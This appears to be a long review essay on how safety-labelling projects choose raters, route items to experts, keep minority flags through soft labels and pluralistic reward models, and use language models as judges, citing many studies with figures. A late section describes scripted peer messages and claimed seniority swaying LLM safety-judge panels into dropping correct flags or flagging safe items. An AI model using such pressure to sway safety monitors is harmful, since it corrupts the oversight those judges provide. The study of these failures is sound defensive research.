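Rachel Freedman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote three papers that treat the choice of rater as a problem for the learning algorithm. They extend the Bradley-Terry model with a number β for the rater's reliability:

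P(the rater prefers A to B) = σ(β × (r_A − r_B))

At β = 0 the rater is tossing a coin, and at a very high β the rater almost always picks the better option.

In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β depend on both the rater and the comparison, so a rater can be reliable on one subject and unreliable on another. They simulated four raters with different specialities and used their comparisons to train a program on two control tasks. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the final score over five runs.

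| Who answers each comparison | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| A random rater | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| The most reliable rater for that comparison | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |

The gain on walking is large, but the pole results vary so much that the gap there could be chance. The experiment also gave the program each rater's true β, which no real project has, so it shows how much good routing could help but not how to achieve it.

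The paper also identifies comparisons that span specialities, for which no rater is reliable. A safety team would face this problem if it asked raters whether a reply with a dangerous drug combination is worse than one with a coded insult. A pharmacist may miss the insult, and someone who recognises it may miss the drug risk. The team could avoid this by having a suitable specialist judge each reply separately.

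In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) gave each simulated rater a single known reliability, β. For each question, their algorithm asks the rater whose answer would most reduce its expected error about the true scores. In a simulation with 21 raters comparing restaurants, this worked better than always asking the most reliable rater.

How often a rater makes mistakes helps show how far apart two options are. A perfectly reliable rater always picks the better option, whether it leads by 0.5 points or by 3. A noisier rater with β = 1 picks it 62 percent of the time when the lead is 0.5 points and 95 percent of the time when it is 3. The algorithm therefore sends comparisons to reliable raters early on to learn which option is better, and to noisier raters later to learn by how much.

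Barnett and colleagues' model doesn't justify a safety team sending drug questions to non-specialists, because it treats errors as random and less likely when one answer is much better than the other. A rater who has never heard of a drug interaction will consistently prefer the reassuring answer, however dangerous it is, and the algorithm would take this consistency as good evidence that the answer is better. They acknowledge that their model leaves out systematic errors, and suggest letting β vary with the subject.

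*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) adds a price for each question, so the algorithm also decides when asking is worthwhile. In simulated recommendations of academic papers, choosing the rater worked much better than picking one at random. The set-up made this likely, since one of the three raters answered at random and another almost did. In a second simulation, of vaccine testing, a program that never paid for a test earned slightly more on average than the one that did, but it never learned which vaccine worked best. A safety team that judged routing only by its short-term cost could make a similar mistake.

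All three papers assume that raters share the same underlying values and differ only in how reliably they express them.

### Routing between people and models

Later systems mostly decide whether a person needs to see an item at all. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2024) trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if humans labeled some of its comparisons and a language model labeled the rest. The mix with the best predicted performance beat using only human labels or only language-model labels. Prompts that raised moderate safety concerns were among those that benefited most from human labels.

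In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when a language model's moderation decision is wrong, using signals such as the probability the language model gives each answer. In one test, GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, got 150 of about 900 decisions wrong. The small model sent 148 decisions to human review, and the published scores imply that about 105 of these were real errors.

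The paper reports that this cut costs from $127 to $38. But its formula appears to count the saving from each caught error twice, first by leaving out the error's cost and then by subtracting it. If each saving is counted once, costs fall by only about 7 percent, because the researchers assume a review costs 64 percent as much as an error. If an error cost ten times as much as a review, the same routing would save about 60 percent.

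The moderation model can also label a case as lacking evidence or as not covered by the policy. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending the first kind to senior reviewers and using the second to improve the policy. This division is sensible because reviewers, however skilled, can't apply a rule the policy doesn't contain.

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) argues that experts should get the items a model knows least about, not those on which people really disagree. Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with 100 human labels for whether one follows from the other. When a tenth of the items were sent for labelling, this method removed 83 percent more error than ranking by total uncertainty. Sending the items with the fewest labels worked about as well.

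This approach needs care in a mixed pool. If a large, stable minority flags the decongestant answer, Lail's method would correctly treat the split as real disagreement that more labels from the same pool cannot reduce, but a pharmacist could still settle the question. The method would work better if it predicted only pharmacists' labels.

An expert's answer is also more useful if it improves the labelling guide as well as the item's label. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), six language models labelled 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions. Experts labelled some of the remarks the models disagreed on and explained their reasoning, and a language model used the explanations to rewrite the labelling guide. Models using the new guide matched the experts' labels 64.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.8 percent for models using a guide that experts had spent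 six months revising. These results come from tutoring and may not apply to safety judgments. Experts also would not have seen a harm that all six models missed, because the models would not have disagreed about it.

### Who counts as an expert?

Publicly, AI companies mostly describe bringing in experts for particular topics. The clinicians who worked with OpenAI on mental health rated replies for safety, and some also wrote ideal replies or advised on the overall approach. Selecting messages by topic makes sense here because OpenAI estimates that only about 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, so a random sample of 10,000 would include about five.

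According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), psychiatrists and psychologists also helped decide when ChatGPT should keep a short note of earlier warning signs, and for how long. Anthropic says its approach to suicide and self-harm draws on in-house specialists and outside partners, including the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which is bringing together clinicians, researchers and people who have had such thoughts to advise on how Claude should respond. Experts who shape a policy influence far more replies than they could read, but the other people or models who apply it may miss what the experts would have seen.

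People with direct experience of a harm may know things that clinicians don't, such as how a well-meant reply sounds to someone in crisis, but belonging to an affected group doesn't guarantee this knowledge. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) recruited 104 people to rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. About half had a relevant background, such as having migrated. The researchers wrote the posts so that people with direct experience would plausibly read them differently, but the two groups gave similar harm ratings.

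Some participants talked briefly with a chatbot about their own experiences before starting the task. They gave an average harm rating of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for those who went straight to the task, and agreed with each other less. The conversation may have reminded them of things they knew, or made them think the researchers wanted them to find harm. Without a gold label, we can't tell whether their ratings were better.

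When recognising a harm takes local knowledge, a project could let a community organisation pick the raters, as in the Chicago study, and then check whether those raters find examples that others miss.

### What if the experts disagree?

Psychiatrists often disagree about chatbot replies even after training together, so an expert review can end in another split vote. Screening programmes ask a third reader to settle disagreements. That works when the question has a factual answer, but when experts differ over values, the third reader just adds another opinion. If 60 percent of psychiatrists would call a reply acceptable and 40 percent would not, a panel of three deciding by majority vote would reject it 35 percent of the time, so the label would depend on who was on the panel.

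Asking the experts why they disagree is more useful. If their answers lead the project to rewrite a rule, it should also recheck the items it has already labelled. If the dispute is about values, whoever is responsible for the policy has to choose, and should record that the experts were divided.

A project should also keep the flags that its experts dismiss. In the Norwegian data, women whose flags were dismissed in discussion had 2.4 times the odds of a cancer diagnosis before the next screening as women neither radiologist had flagged. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest screening women with dismissed flags again after one year instead of two. A safety team could send dismissed flags to a different expert, starting with those where a mistake could be fatal.

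## Do labels that keep the disagreement protect minority flags?

A project can also record a disagreement instead of settling it. If one of five raters flags a reply, the reply gets a soft label of 0.2, the share of raters who flagged it. A majority vote would produce the hard label "safe", or 0.

A classifier learns from soft labels by making its cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

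Here q is the soft label and p is the share of flags the classifier predicts. The loss is lowest at p = q, so for the decongestant answer that only the pharmacist flagged, the classifier should learn to predict 0.2. The hard label replaces that 0.2 with 0, the same target as for an answer nobody flagged, so training pushes p towards 0.

The flag now affects the prediction but may still not affect the decision. A filter that blocks replies when p is above 0.5 treats 0.2 and 0 alike, so the user gets the same dangerous advice as under majority vote. The cut-off has to be lowered as well. In the example pool, the average share of flags is 26 percent for harmful replies and 5 percent for safe ones. A classifier that correctly predicted these averages would separate the two kinds perfectly with a cut-off of 0.15, but would catch no harmful replies with a cut-off of 0.5.

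Hard labels can preserve some of this signal. With panels of three, the majority still labels harmful replies as harmful more often than it does safe replies, and a classifier that saw many similar replies could learn that difference. With panels of 21, the majority almost never labels a harmful reply correctly, while the average soft label for a harmful reply stays at 26 percent, so soft labels help most when panels are large. With either kind of label, the classifier must be able to tell from the text which replies are similar, which the reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on every vote apparently could not do.

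### Three ways to train on the same posts

HateXplain is a collection of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three raters as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* used it to train three versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018. The first learned from majority labels and the second from soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters, and its prediction was the average of those outputs.

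| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when raters agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy when raters disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Predictions on disputed posts that matched a minority rater | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers on posts disputed between "hate speech" and "offensive" | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

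Soft labels made almost no difference to accuracy. But the accuracy figures appear to treat the majority label as correct, so a model that matched a lone dissenter's label would score lower. The third row is a better test of whether the minority gained influence, and it shows an increase of less than two percentage points. The clearest benefit, shown in the last row, is that the soft-label model was less confident when it was wrong. A moderation team could use low confidence to decide which posts a person should check.

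The study's headline result is that 405 of the 950 disputed test posts (42.6 percent) divided raters only between "hate speech" and "offensive". All three raters objected to those posts and differed over how bad they were, so these are not minority flags in the sense that one rater saw harm where the others saw none. Those flags are among the 782 test posts that the majority called normal, where one rater disagreed on 278 (35.5 percent). The accuracy figures for disputed posts combine these 278 with all the other disputes.

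Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the disputes at the boundary. Raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58 percent of the pairs who chose different labels, both raters had highlighted at least half of the words that either had highlighted. They had mostly noticed the same words but put the boundary between labels in different places. The study has no information about the raters' backgrounds, so it can't show whether culture or personal habit accounts for the difference.

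### A separate prediction for each rater

The third HateXplain model follows a design by Davani and colleagues. A shared network processes the text, and a small output layer for each rater predicts that person's label. The shared network learns from every label, while each output layer learns only from its own rater's labels. Training took 22 minutes on Davani and colleagues' hate-speech data, compared with 21 for a standard model and 158 for 18 separate models, one per rater.

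Those data were 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, with about three labels each from a pool of 18 raters. To compare their model with a standard one, the researchers took a majority vote of its 18 predictions for each post and checked it against the majority label. Their model had an F1 score of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for the standard model. But it caught only 60.0 percent of the posts that the majority had called hate speech, while the standard model caught 68.8 percent. Its F1 score was higher because it raised fewer false alarms, but a safety team would be looking for a model that misses less hate speech.

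The 18 separate predictions are more useful than the combined one. Davani and colleagues measured how divided the predictions were by multiplying the share predicting hate speech by the share predicting none, which gives 0 for a unanimous prediction and 0.25 for an even split. Among posts that the model passed, this measure averaged 0.040 for posts it was right to pass and 0.141 for hate speech it had missed. A team could send passed posts with divided predictions to a reviewer, or flag them automatically, as the researchers suggest. This would not catch every miss, because the predictions for some missed posts were almost unanimous.

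Averaging the outputs, as the HateXplain study did, lets the majority outweigh the dissenters again after the model has learned their views. The study acknowledges this and suggests jury learning as a stronger alternative.

### Choosing whose predicted votes count

In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), the developer chooses a jury by filling each of, say, twelve seats with a description such as "Black woman" or "political conservative". For each new comment, the system draws raters from the dataset who fit the descriptions, predicts the score each would give, and averages the scores. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median of their averages, so that bad predictions for a few people don't decide the result.

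The prediction method comes from systems that recommend films. It combines the text of the comment with what the model has learned about the rater and the groups they belong to. The training data were 107,620 social media comments with five ratings each, from a pool of 17,280 people. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one score for everyone.

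Eighteen moderators of online communities composed juries for judging toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-White people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. Using these juries changed 14 percent of the classifications. This is evidence that the choice of jury matters, but it doesn't show that the new decisions were better. The moderators were choosing whose judgment should count, and there was no gold label to check the decisions against.

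Gordon and colleagues object to soft labels because a developer who knows that 40 percent of people would call a comment toxic still doesn't know who those people are. Their method supplies that information, but a jury still combines its members' scores. One pharmacist among twelve jurors would have little effect on the decongestant answer. The developer could give pharmacists most of the seats whenever a reply mentions a medicine, much as the paper describes giving women extra seats for news about women's rights. Like topic routing, this works only if somebody realises in advance that the topic needs specialists.

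### Predicting what the targeted group would think

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, used the same comments but relied on a model to choose the relevant raters. One part of their system identifies the group a comment might harm. Another predicts how offensive a particular rater would find the comment, using a short description of that person's demographics and answers to a survey about life online. The system then predicts ratings for members of the targeted group.

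| Average error on the targeted group's ratings | Standard model | Targeted-group model |
|---|---|---|
| Each member's rating | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| The members' average rating | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Ratings of comments that the group found offensive | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The improvement is consistent, but each comment had only five raters, so a group's average must often have come from one or two people. Finding the right group was harder. On 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, the system named exactly the right group or groups 58 percent of the time and was at least partly right 81 percent of the time. A third of the groups it missed were targets of comments about race.

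Fleisig and colleagues suggest comparing the predicted ratings with the majority label and sending a comment to human moderators when the two differ. This could catch a coded insult that most raters accept, if the model correctly identifies the group it targets. It would not help with the decongestant answer, which endangers people who take a certain drug rather than members of a demographic group. A safety team would need a similar model that predicts which expertise a reply calls for.

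### How well can models predict raters now?

These three systems used small models that are now several years old. A more recent comparison comes from the Learning With Disagreements shared task, a recurring contest in which teams work on the same datasets. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, in which 15 teams tried to predict soft labels, individual raters' labels, or both. The four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and whether one statement follows from another. None covered harm, the focus of the 2023 edition.

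Results depended heavily on the dataset. In one, four raters labelled every pair of statements and explained their answers. The best system got 12.4 percent of individual labels wrong, compared with 34.5 percent for always guessing the most common label. The leading systems used the explanations, which may have made the labels easier to predict. The irony dataset had 506 raters working in nine languages. The best system there got 28.9 percent wrong, compared with 31.6 percent for always guessing the most common label, and no other team did significantly better than that guess.

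Soft labels were easier to predict. On the irony data, 7 of the 9 teams did better than always guessing the most common distribution. But even the best system's predicted share was off by about 21 percentage points on average. An error that large could easily hide the difference between 26 and 5 percent in the example pool.

The winning team put as many of a rater's earlier labels as possible into a large language model's prompt, and adding demographics made little difference. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) came second with a similar method that used ten examples per rater (*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*). A rater's past labels therefore seem to be a better guide to their judgments than their demographics, at least for large models. One team using a smaller model benefited from information about nationality and ethnicity. The top three teams all built their soft labels from predicted individual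 labels.

How the organisers score entries also affects which methods look good. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di*, an entry to the 2023 edition, predicted each rater separately and did no better than a simple baseline. Its developers argued that the official scores measured the overall level of disagreement and gave no credit for capturing individual views. The 2025 edition added a separate ranking for individual predictions and stopped scoring soft labels by cross-entropy. Under cross-entropy, even a perfect prediction has a loss of 0.50 when the soft label is 0.2, compared with 0 when the raters are unanimous.

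Every rater in the 2025 test data had also appeared in the training data, so the contest doesn't show how well these systems would predict a new rater's judgments. A company would need them to do that whenever its rater pool changed.

### Reward models with a range of scores

In distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single one. In one version, the model gives each reply a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and assumes that

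P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the normal distribution. Another version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. Both versions learn from ordinary comparisons and need no record of who made them.

A developer can then penalise replies whose value is in dispute by ranking replies by a low quantile. The 1 percent quantile is the score that a reply would fall below only 1 percent of the time, or μ − 2.33s for a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. Suppose a reassuring answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while a cautious answer has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The reassuring answer has the higher mean, but its 1 percent quantile is −1.33, below the cautious answer's 0.03.

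The researchers tested this approach on the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels described earlier, using the same jailbreak prompts. They also measured how often it matched raters' choice of the more helpful of two replies to an ordinary prompt.

| Reward model | Harmful reply scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
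| Mean and standard deviation, ranked by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, ranked by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without the quantile, both distributional models preferred harmful replies more often than the standard model did. As with soft labels and the 0.5 cut-off, storing the disagreement did not protect minority flags until the decision rule used it. The best result came with a drop of two percentage points in helpfulness accuracy.

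The hidden context in this experiment was the raters' instructions, not who the raters were, so it doesn't test whether a low quantile would protect the fifth of raters who notice a drug interaction. For that protection to work, the model would have to predict from the text that people dispute the decongestant answer. A 1 percent quantile can also give a near-veto to any group larger than 1 percent, including people who object to a harmless topic.

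The method may be more useful for detecting that something is missing from the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of variation in scores that came from differences between replies rather than from the spread within each reply's range. In the normal-distribution version, this share was 89 percent for the helpfulness labels and 77 percent for the harmlessness labels, but 53 percent for the mixture. A team could take a low figure as a warning that raters were applying different standards, even if nobody had recorded which standard each rater used.

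Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, object that a range of scores leaves the reason for the disagreement unstated. They propose writing down the context and asking which reply is better given it. If the stated context is "the user takes an older antidepressant", the safe answer about the decongestant should score clearly higher, and no minority has to be protected. To test whether models use this context, they created more than 20,000 examples in which changing it reverses the preferred reply. Existing models sometimes gave the context too little weight, and training on the examples helped considerably. This approach suits a harm that depends on a known fact about the user, but someone has to know that the fact matters.

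### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, keep a separate reward model for each group of raters. The method finds the groups from the raters' choices. It assigns each rater to whichever reward model best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats both steps. The chatbot then trains towards

maximise: average reward of the worst-off group − β × KL(trained chatbot, starting chatbot)

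To show the problem with a single reward model, the researchers had GPT-4 play raters with opposite tastes. One group wanted answers a child could understand, and the other wanted answers only a PhD student could follow. When the groups were the same size, the model correctly predicted 70.4 percent of the second group's choices. With ten raters in the first group for every one in the second, accuracy for the second group fell to 42.0 percent, so the model more often than not chose the reply that group liked less.

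They then compared chatbots trained in different ways. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by the second group's taste, preferred each chatbot's answers to those of the original chatbot.

| What the second group wanted | One reward model, groups 10:1 | One reward model, equal groups | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level answers | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Full background information | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
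| An unfriendly tone | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

MaxMin did best for all three minorities, and their majorities also did slightly better than with one reward model trained on the 10:1 mixture. But MaxMin appears to have learned its groups from an equal mixture, so the fairer comparison is with the middle column, where the gain is 2 to 8 points. Each figure comes from only about 50 prompts, so the margin of error is around 14 points. The groups also disagreed about style, not harm.

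The max-min rule would choose the alternative that affects nobody over the earlier reply, which gives 80 percent of people 1 point each and takes 10 points from each of the others. It would make the same choice if the reply gave the majority 100 points each, or took only 1 from each person in the minority. The rule protects whichever group does worst, whether or not that group is right about the harm, so it could also benefit a group that hated safety warnings.

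Comparing groups is also difficult because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. If a developer added 12 to every score in the minority's reward model, the model would predict the same choices, but the majority would look worse off and the rule would choose the harmful reply. The developer therefore has to set the zero in the same way for each group, such as at the group's average score for the original chatbot's replies.

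### What do these methods need from raters?

A soft label is a rough estimate when the panel is small. If 20 percent of all raters would flag a reply, the share who flag it on a random panel has a standard error of 23 percentage points with 3 raters, 9 points with 20 and 4 points with 100. Training a model on many similar replies can average out some of this error, but a team still needs a large panel to check the model's prediction for a single reply.

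Methods that predict individuals also need many labels from each person. In a set of emotion labels from 82 raters, Davani and colleagues found that 29 raters had labelled fewer than 1,000 items each and six had labelled fewer than 100. Some had never used the label the model was supposed to learn. When the researchers kept only the 53 most active raters, their model beat the standard one on four of six emotions, up from two, though most of the differences were small. The shortage is worse for rare harms. Gordon and colleagues' raters judged about 31 comments each on average. If 2 percent of items contained a certain harm, about half of such raters would never have seen an example of it.

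Predicting a person's judgments also requires information that could identify them. Fleisig and colleagues' data had no rater identifiers, but more than 91 percent of the combinations of demographic and survey answers belonged to a single person. The researchers found that three answers predicted individual ratings almost as well as a full demographic profile: the rater's race, which social media they used, and whether they considered toxic posts a problem. The average error was 0.79 with either set of information. Collecting less information reduces the risk, but a rater's past labels can reveal political or religious views even without a name.

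The smallest groups remain the hardest to serve. Gordon and colleagues' interface does not let a developer fill a jury seat if the dataset has too few people who fit the description, and prompts the developer to collect more data. Davani and colleagues suggest grouping raters who tend to agree and predicting each group's label, which reduces the number of labels needed from each person. But two pharmacists in a pool of hundreds could end up in a group with people who know nothing about medicines. Fleisig and colleagues warn against replacing the people concerned with predictions, and suggest using the predictions to find the items on which a community's own judgment would be most valuable.

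## What happens to minority judgments when models do the rating?

Many developers now have a language model rate content from a written policy, with few or no human labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two free models built for this. The developer supplies a policy and a piece of content, and the model reasons about whether the content breaks the policy and returns a label. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, which it trained by rewarding labels that matched experts' judgments. In some launches, such safety reasoning used up to 16 percent of total computing power.

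If one model replaces the five raters who judged the decongestant answer, the record holds one label instead of a 4–1 split. If the model misses the drug interaction that the pharmacist warned about, there is no dissenting vote for anyone to follow up.

### Agreement with the average rater

Developers usually justify replacing people by showing that a model's ratings match theirs on average. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024), an early test of this, had five models rate the 350 DICES conversations. GPT-4's safe/unsafe ratings correlated at 0.59 with the share of raters who called each conversation unsafe, compared with 0.51 for the median rater and 0.72 for the average of three random raters.

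A model's high correlation with the raters' average is almost no evidence that it catches what only a minority of raters flag. Suppose 1,000 replies include 200 crude insults that 80 percent of raters flag, 20 dangerous drug answers that 20 percent flag, and 780 harmless replies that 5 percent flag. A model that flags only the insults has a correlation of 0.998 with the raters' average. A model that flags both the insults and the drug answers labels every reply correctly, but its correlation is lower, at 0.963, because most raters did not flag the drug answers.

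GPT-4 flagged 21 conversations that the majority of raters passed. In 15 of them, the chatbot had stereotyped a group or responded neutrally to a hateful remark. GPT-4 also passed 27 conversations that most raters called unsafe, including 17 in which the user asked for advice and got an innocuous reply. All 48 disagreements lower GPT-4's correlation with the raters, regardless of who was right.

A newer test has the same bias towards the majority. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and measures agreement again. The model passes if disagreement grows by no more than about a tenth. In a simulation with two groups of raters who held different views, a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool.

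On DICES-350, agreement among people was 0.20 (Krippendorff's alpha). Ten of eleven models, including recent ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, lowered it to between 0.06 and 0.16. The models may have rated badly, or sided with the safety experts, who often disagreed with the crowd. For projects that want to preserve minority views, Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group, or also failing any model that makes the labels more uniform than people's.

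A model looks even better when it is checked against majority labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between models and people was 0.08 higher on average when the comparison used the majority label instead of individual coders' labels. The paper warns that the majority label may have overridden a defensible minority reading.

### Can a model predict who would object?

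A developer can instead ask a model what share of people would object. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using five sets of labels: one for hate speech, three for emotions and one for preferences between chatbot replies.

They used two main measures. The first is the correlation between predicted and actual division among raters, with division measured by the same product of shares that Davani and colleagues used. The second is the average gap between the predicted and actual shares. They also applied the second measure to a set of contested items, on which at least two raters dissented and the minority made up a third to a half of raters.

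The study compared ordinary chat models with models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, whose training rewards correct answers to problems a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. Results were mixed on a random sample of items, but on contested items the R1 models won only 18 percent of matched comparisons. The table shows the average error on contested items in percentage points. The last column shows the error of a small model trained on thousands of human labels.

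| Labels | Chat models, asked to reason first | R1 models | Small trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 20.7 | 22.2 | 24.6 |
| Preferred reply | 20.2 | 24.0 | 9.4 |
| Positive emotion | 23.7 | 26.0 | 14.8 |
| Negative emotion | 21.7 | 26.1 | 15.3 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 19.3 | 24.6 | 13.8 |

The R1 models often did worse, but not by much, and the gap was smallest for hate speech, the task closest to safety. More worryingly, both kinds of language model did worse than a rule that always predicts an even split. The rule had an advantage, since it could never be off by more than 17 points on these items and the models had not been told that the items were contested. The items also leave out cases like the pharmacist's, where only one rater in five dissents.

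Ni and colleagues read the reasoning on 40 items and found that in 85 percent of cases the R1 models' reasoning relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way. The chat models took more account of people's different backgrounds. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in other reasoning models. When asked what share of a group would find a comment toxic, the models drifted into judging the comment against a rubric. This is useful to a developer who wants a rule enforced, but it is a problem in a system meant to predict dissent.

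Asking the chat models to reason first improved their predictions on contested items in 70 percent of comparisons, so reasoning is not always harmful. The wording of the question mattered more than reasoning did. Asking a model for a percentage almost always worked better than asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers, probably because one model's answers vary too little to represent those of a group of people.

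Model estimates can still be more accurate than a very small panel. In Amin and colleagues' study, one model estimate of the share of women who would find a comment toxic was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels. So few labels give only a rough estimate of the share, which makes their accuracy a low bar to match.

On DICES, the estimates got worse as groups became more specific, and were generally worse for less common groups. Movva and colleagues report that GPT-4 also failed to predict which of two racial groups would find a conversation more unsafe. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the groups that are most easily outvoted.

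Pharmacists are a small group too, but a model doesn't need to predict their opinions if it has the information that the two drugs interact. On questions of fact, the model could fill the specialist's role, though it still has to apply the information it has. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that models are better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

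### Why is a panel of models worth so few votes?

Some developers have several models vote, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Oesterling and colleagues found that pairs of models gave conflicting labels on 10 to 20 percent of BeaverTails items. But models also tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effective number of votes.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* applies the formula for correlated votes to GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three leading models from different companies. On 300 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the correlation between their errors was 0.60. The three models were therefore worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.60), or about 1.4 independent votes. The models were right 71 percent of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68 percent of the time.

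Models learn from similar text and go through similar later training, so they can develop the same blind spots. If several developers train on majority-vote labels, their models may all learn to miss the harms that most raters miss. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they share a developer or an architecture, or are similar in size. More accurate models were also more likely to give the same wrong answer as each other.

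Choosing models from different companies may not help much. On a general benchmark, errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). Adding five small open models to six leading ones worked better. The small models were less accurate, but they made different mistakes. On the safety data, adding them raised the effective number of votes from 2.0 to 3.1 and majority accuracy from 67.3 to 71.3 percent.

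These studies count any departure from the reference label as an error, so some of the errors that models share may be correct dissent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* used the majority label from 100 people as the reference. If all nine models chose the same label as 40 of those people, the study would count nine errors. Across three datasets, the nine models amounted to 2.2 to 2.5 effective votes, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for human raters.

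On one of those datasets, when all nine models agreed with each other, they still differed from the human majority about 9 percent of the time. Routing items based on model disagreement would miss all of those cases.

### What happens when models see each other's votes?

Some LLM panels let their members read a shared discussion before voting. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested the effect on six small open models with items from six safety datasets. Each model judged an item alone, then again after reading a message from six invented peers, who either all gave the wrong label or all abstained. The panel flagged an item if at least four of its six models did.

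| Safe items wrongly flagged | Average model | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Judging alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Peers all say "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

In one example, all six models judged a question about how to gut a fish to be safe, then flagged it as unsafe after reading the message. Most of the panel now made the same mistake, so the majority vote amplified it, as the jury theorem predicts. Even one mistaken peer made models about 12 percentage points more likely to abandon a correct "safe" judgment, so one model's false alarm can spread to others.

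The models followed peers who pushed them towards "unsafe" about 75 percent of the time, but followed those who pushed them towards "safe" only 17 percent of the time. A model that flagged a harm would therefore usually keep its flag, though the flag is of little use if the panel flags everything else too. Claimed seniority also swayed some models. When a supposed senior reviewer called a harmful item safe, one model dropped 99 percent of its correct flags, while two others dropped none.

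The peers were scripted text, and real discussions may have a weaker or stronger effect. Results for OpenAI's models varied widely. Depending on the dataset, the wrong message overturned 8 to 20 percent of GPT-4.1 mini's correct "safe" judgments and 12 to 58 percent of the newer GPT-5.4 mini's. Telling a model afterwards to think independently only partly undid the effect. Hu and Qu suggest keeping the models' contexts separate, which would also preserve a lone flag as it was before any discussion.

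### Should a few models be able to veto?

Model judges can also accept work they should reject. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges accepted more than 96 percent of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25 percent of the invalid ones. A majority vote among the judges caught 19.2 percent of the invalid comments.

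The researchers then tried a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. It caught 30.9 percent of the invalid comments and wrongly rejected 4.5 percent of the valid ones. About 7.5 percent of comments were invalid, so out of 1,000 the veto would catch 23 of the 75 invalid comments, instead of 14, and reject about 42 valid ones.

The aim was to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. Across six models with human labels, the largest error was 2.8 percentage points with the veto and 4.8 with a majority vote. Before the team repaired missing and badly formatted votes, the largest error with a majority vote was 14.8 points. The repair hardly changed the error with the veto.

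Even a one-vote veto would have missed about a quarter of the invalid comments, because no judge objected to them, and it would have rejected up to 42 percent of the valid ones. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four votes was the best threshold, and a safety team would need human labels to find its own. The models that Hu and Qu tested already flagged too many safe items, and a veto would make that worse.

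### What can model raters do better?

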